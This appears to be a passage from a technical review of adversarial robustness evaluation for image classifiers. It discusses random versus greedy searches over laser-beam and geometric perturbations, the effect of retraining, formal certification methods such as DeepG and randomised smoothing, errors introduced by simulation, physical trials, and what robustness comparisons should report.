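Suppose 1% of beams fool the original classifier on some image, and retraining reduces this to 0.1%. The chance of finding a failure with 500 random beams drops from 99% to 39%, but with 5,000 beams it is back to 99%. Retraining made the failures rarer without removing them, so a search that finds none may have tried too few beams.

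Three further tests could help to separate these cases:

- Continue the search on the images that survived, with a much larger budget, and plot successes against queries. A curve that keeps rising means that failures remain.
- Draw the same few thousand random beams for both classifiers and compare the share that fails on each image. This doesn't depend on how well the greedy search works.
- Take the beams that fooled the original classifier and try them on the retrained one. If many still work, the original failures survived and the new search simply missed them.

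If a random search makes n independent draws and the model labels them all correctly, then with 95% confidence the model fails on less than about 3/n of the parameter range. For example, after 3,000 beams without a failure, it probably fails on less than 0.1% of the range. A failed greedy search gives no such bound, because most of its queries test beams close to one another.

Whether rarer failures are good enough depends on the purpose. A tenfold drop in the share of failing beams is a gain if light falls on the object by accident, but it matters much less if an attacker can make ten times as many queries.

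### Objects outside the training set

Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on misclassified poses of their 30 objects, together with the original photographs. The median error on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects, from classes that the network had trained on, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. (The table's caption describes the test poses as random, while the text calls them adversarial.)

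A search varies only the pose of one particular fire truck. If it fails after retraining, the network may have learned to recognise that truck from every side without learning much about fire trucks in general. Seven held-out objects are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between them and the objects used in retraining is so large that precision hardly matters. Confident errors, with a score above 0.7, fell from 48.2% to 33.3% on the held-out objects, so the training carried over a little. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that training on many more 3D objects might improve this result.

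This problem is milder for the rotation and laser defences. Both studies tested their defences on new photographs, but with the same kind of transformation or beam as in training.

### Proving that no failure exists

Proving that an image is robust requires covering every setting, including those between the tested points. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) describes the usual method, called certification. A program finds a simple mathematical shape that contains every picture a transformation can produce, then calculates how the network's layers change that shape. If every output in the final shape has the correct label, the image is certified.

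In an invented example, a black picture contains one pixel of brightness 100, and the only parameter, θ, shifts it right by between 0 and 1 pixel. Blending gives the original pixel a brightness of 100(1 − θ) and its right-hand neighbour 100θ. Suppose the classifier is correct whenever these two values add up to less than 150. They always add up to 100, so no failure exists, but the program has to prove that.

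The simplest program finds the highest value of each pixel separately. It can split the range of θ into smaller cells and repeat the calculation for each.

| Number of cells | Highest possible sum in any cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 100 = 200 | undecided |
| 2 | 100 + 50 = 150 | undecided |
| 4 | 100 + 25 = 125 | certified |

With one cell, the shape includes a picture that no shift can produce, in which both pixels have a brightness of 100, so an undecided cell doesn't mean that a failure exists. Splitting the range removes most of these impossible pictures, and four cells are enough for a proof. Testing the classifier at four points wouldn't be enough for one, because it gives no information about the shifts in between.

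Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead enclose each pixel's value between two sloping lines. Their system, DeepG, can handle combinations of transformations such as rotation and scaling. In the example, the lines would be exactly 100(1 − θ) and 100θ, which sum to 100, so one cell would be enough.

Real pixel values follow curves. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepG samples the pixel's value at several angles, fits a line below the samples, and then lowers the line to allow for the angles in between. If the gap between the pixel's value and the line changes by at most 4 brightness levels per degree, and every angle is within half a degree of a sample, lowering the line by 2 levels is always enough to keep it below the curve. DeepG builds an upper line in the same way.

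Computation is the main obstacle. Splitting each parameter into 100 parts gives 100 cells for one parameter, a million for three and a trillion for six. Each cell takes more work than an ordinary query, and the enclosing shape tends to get looser from layer to layer, so deep networks need smaller cells. DeepG also solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. Cohen and colleagues replaced these problems with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, which made the method up to 526 times faster. They want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues describe a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. They also verified a network for autonomous driving.

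*TSS* (2020) uses a statistical method called randomised smoothing, and claims the first rigorous certification against this kind of transformation on standard ImageNet. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes a vote. Suppose the alteration is a brightness change with a standard deviation of σ, and the correct class wins a share p of the copies, with p above one half. The vote then stays correct for any brightness change smaller than

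σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 20 levels and p = 97.7%, the limit is 40 levels, provided no pixel value is capped at black or white. Rotations need an extra allowance, because rotating a picture twice blends its pixels twice and doesn't give quite the same result as a single rotation.

This guarantee applies only to the voting classifier. The program also has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. For that reason, Cohen and colleagues reject smoothing for their purpose.

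Certification can also prove that a model fails. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to certify adversarial examples against geometric transformations, which shows that every setting in a range fools the network. This would answer the earlier question of how much room for error a failing setting has.

All these methods need guaranteed limits on how much the picture changes within a cell. Rotation with blending has an explicit formula that provides them. The simulated laser beam has one too, so certification should be possible in principle, although the beam's sudden cutoff would need separate treatment. A rendered object is harder because the picture can change abruptly when a surface comes into view. If the renderer is a neural network, the program would have to bound that network as well. A real lamp and camera have no exact formula from which to derive the limits.

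Certification is useful alongside a search even when it succeeds for only some images. If it succeeds for 40% of images, and the model misclassifies another 45% either initially or under parameters the search finds, the worst-case accuracy lies between 40% and 55%. Further effort should go to the remaining 15%, which are undecided.

### Errors in the simulation

A search or a certificate covers only the pictures that the simulation can produce. If real light behaves differently from simulated light, the classifier may fail at settings where it labels every simulated picture correctly. More queries reduce the search error but not this simulation error.

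The details of a simulation can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. Rotating a photograph leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with either black or a mirror image of the photograph. When they trained a classifier with one filling and tested it with the other, accuracy dropped significantly. A real camera would show more of the scene in those corners, so results with either filling don't transfer directly to a tilted camera.

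Alcorn and colleagues checked their renders in two ways. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.23% of renders from common viewpoints and 77.45% of real ImageNet photographs. They also matched 116 real photographs with renders in the same pose, and most of the renders looked real to them when shown alone. They used these checks to help choose the best 30 of about 100 purchased models, so the 83.23% probably overstates the renders' realism somewhat. It also covers ordinary poses, while most failures occur in unusual ones. For unusual poses, they reproduced some misclassified poses from photographs on the internet. This evidence is more relevant, but it covers only poses that someone has photographed.

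Physical trials test the simulation directly. In their indoor trial, Duan and colleagues attacked a banana, a conch and a stop sign against a black background, using three low-power laser pointers of different colours. Every attack succeeded. If the trial consisted of nine independent attempts, one for each object and colour, nine successes would put the true success rate above 72% with 95% confidence. But attempts on the same object are not independent. Treating each object as a single attempt lowers that limit to 37%, and even this assumes the three objects are a random sample of some larger group.

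The predicted labels are more informative than the 100% figure. The top three labels in the photographs were similar to those in the simulation, with slight differences for the 680 nm laser, whose beam was harder to photograph. This suggests that the simulation was fairly accurate for these objects at the settings the search selected. The comparison doesn't show whether the simulation missed any real failures. Finding those would require photographs at randomly chosen settings, including ones where the simulated label was correct.

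The outdoor trial succeeded 77.43% of the time on a stop sign. Duan and colleagues don't give the number of attempts, but if the percentage is a single correctly rounded fraction, there were at least 226, because no smaller number gives 77.43%. With 226 independent attempts, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points. But that many attempts may well be frames from a few videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the real uncertainty could be much larger.

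Duan and colleagues also give no failure rate for the same sign without a beam, which would show how many errors had other causes, or with a beam at a random position, which would show whether the search had helped. The outdoor trial is good evidence that a failure found in simulation can occur outdoors. It can't support a general success rate for traffic signs, let alone one for a moving car, because they say that changing surroundings remain a weakness of the method.

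### What a comparison should report

To tell a robust model from a weak search, a reader needs to know the bounds on every parameter, the total number of queries, including those from failed searches, and the number of restarts. The reader also needs a comparison with random sampling on the same images, using the same number of queries, and a measure of uncertainty. Three of the studies discussed here compare as follows.

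| | Engstrom and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Barbany Mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | stated | partly stated | stated |
| Cost of failed searches | fixed by the method | unclear | fixed by the method |
| Starts per search | one for the gradient search | up to 200 | one |
| Random sampling at equal cost | no, 10 draws against 200 steps | no | yes, with 10 evaluations each |
| Uncertainty | not given | not given | spread over three networks |

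The unequal budgets in the first study don't undermine its main result, because the method with the smaller budget performed better. Barbany Mayor's work, a supervised project on handwritten digits, comes closest to covering the full list.

A margin of error should cover variation between training runs as well as the choice of test images. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error is about 1.3 points for the laser attack's 95.1% and, if the second test was the same size, about 2.6 points for the 77.2% after retraining. The drop is clearly larger than either error. But Duan and colleagues report only one retrained network, and another training run might have given a different result. Barbany Mayor trained three networks with a local search over six parameters. Two each kept 71.4% accuracy under ten random draws, and the average of 54.03% implies that the third kept only about 19%.

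More recent evaluations meet parts of this standard. *Eva-VLA* (2025) states its search budget but doesn't include a random-sampling baseline with the same budget. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) gives a physical reason for its bounds. *VisualJevBench* (2026) audits its successful attacks, and every comparison should do the same.

Most of the image classifiers in these studies were designed between 2012 and 2021, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the multimodal models of 2026. Many current models return only an answer, without confidence scores, so the usual greedy and gradient searches don't work on them, but random sampling does. If a model gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, and it answers correctly at 300 randomly drawn settings of an image, a tester can report with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of the permitted range.
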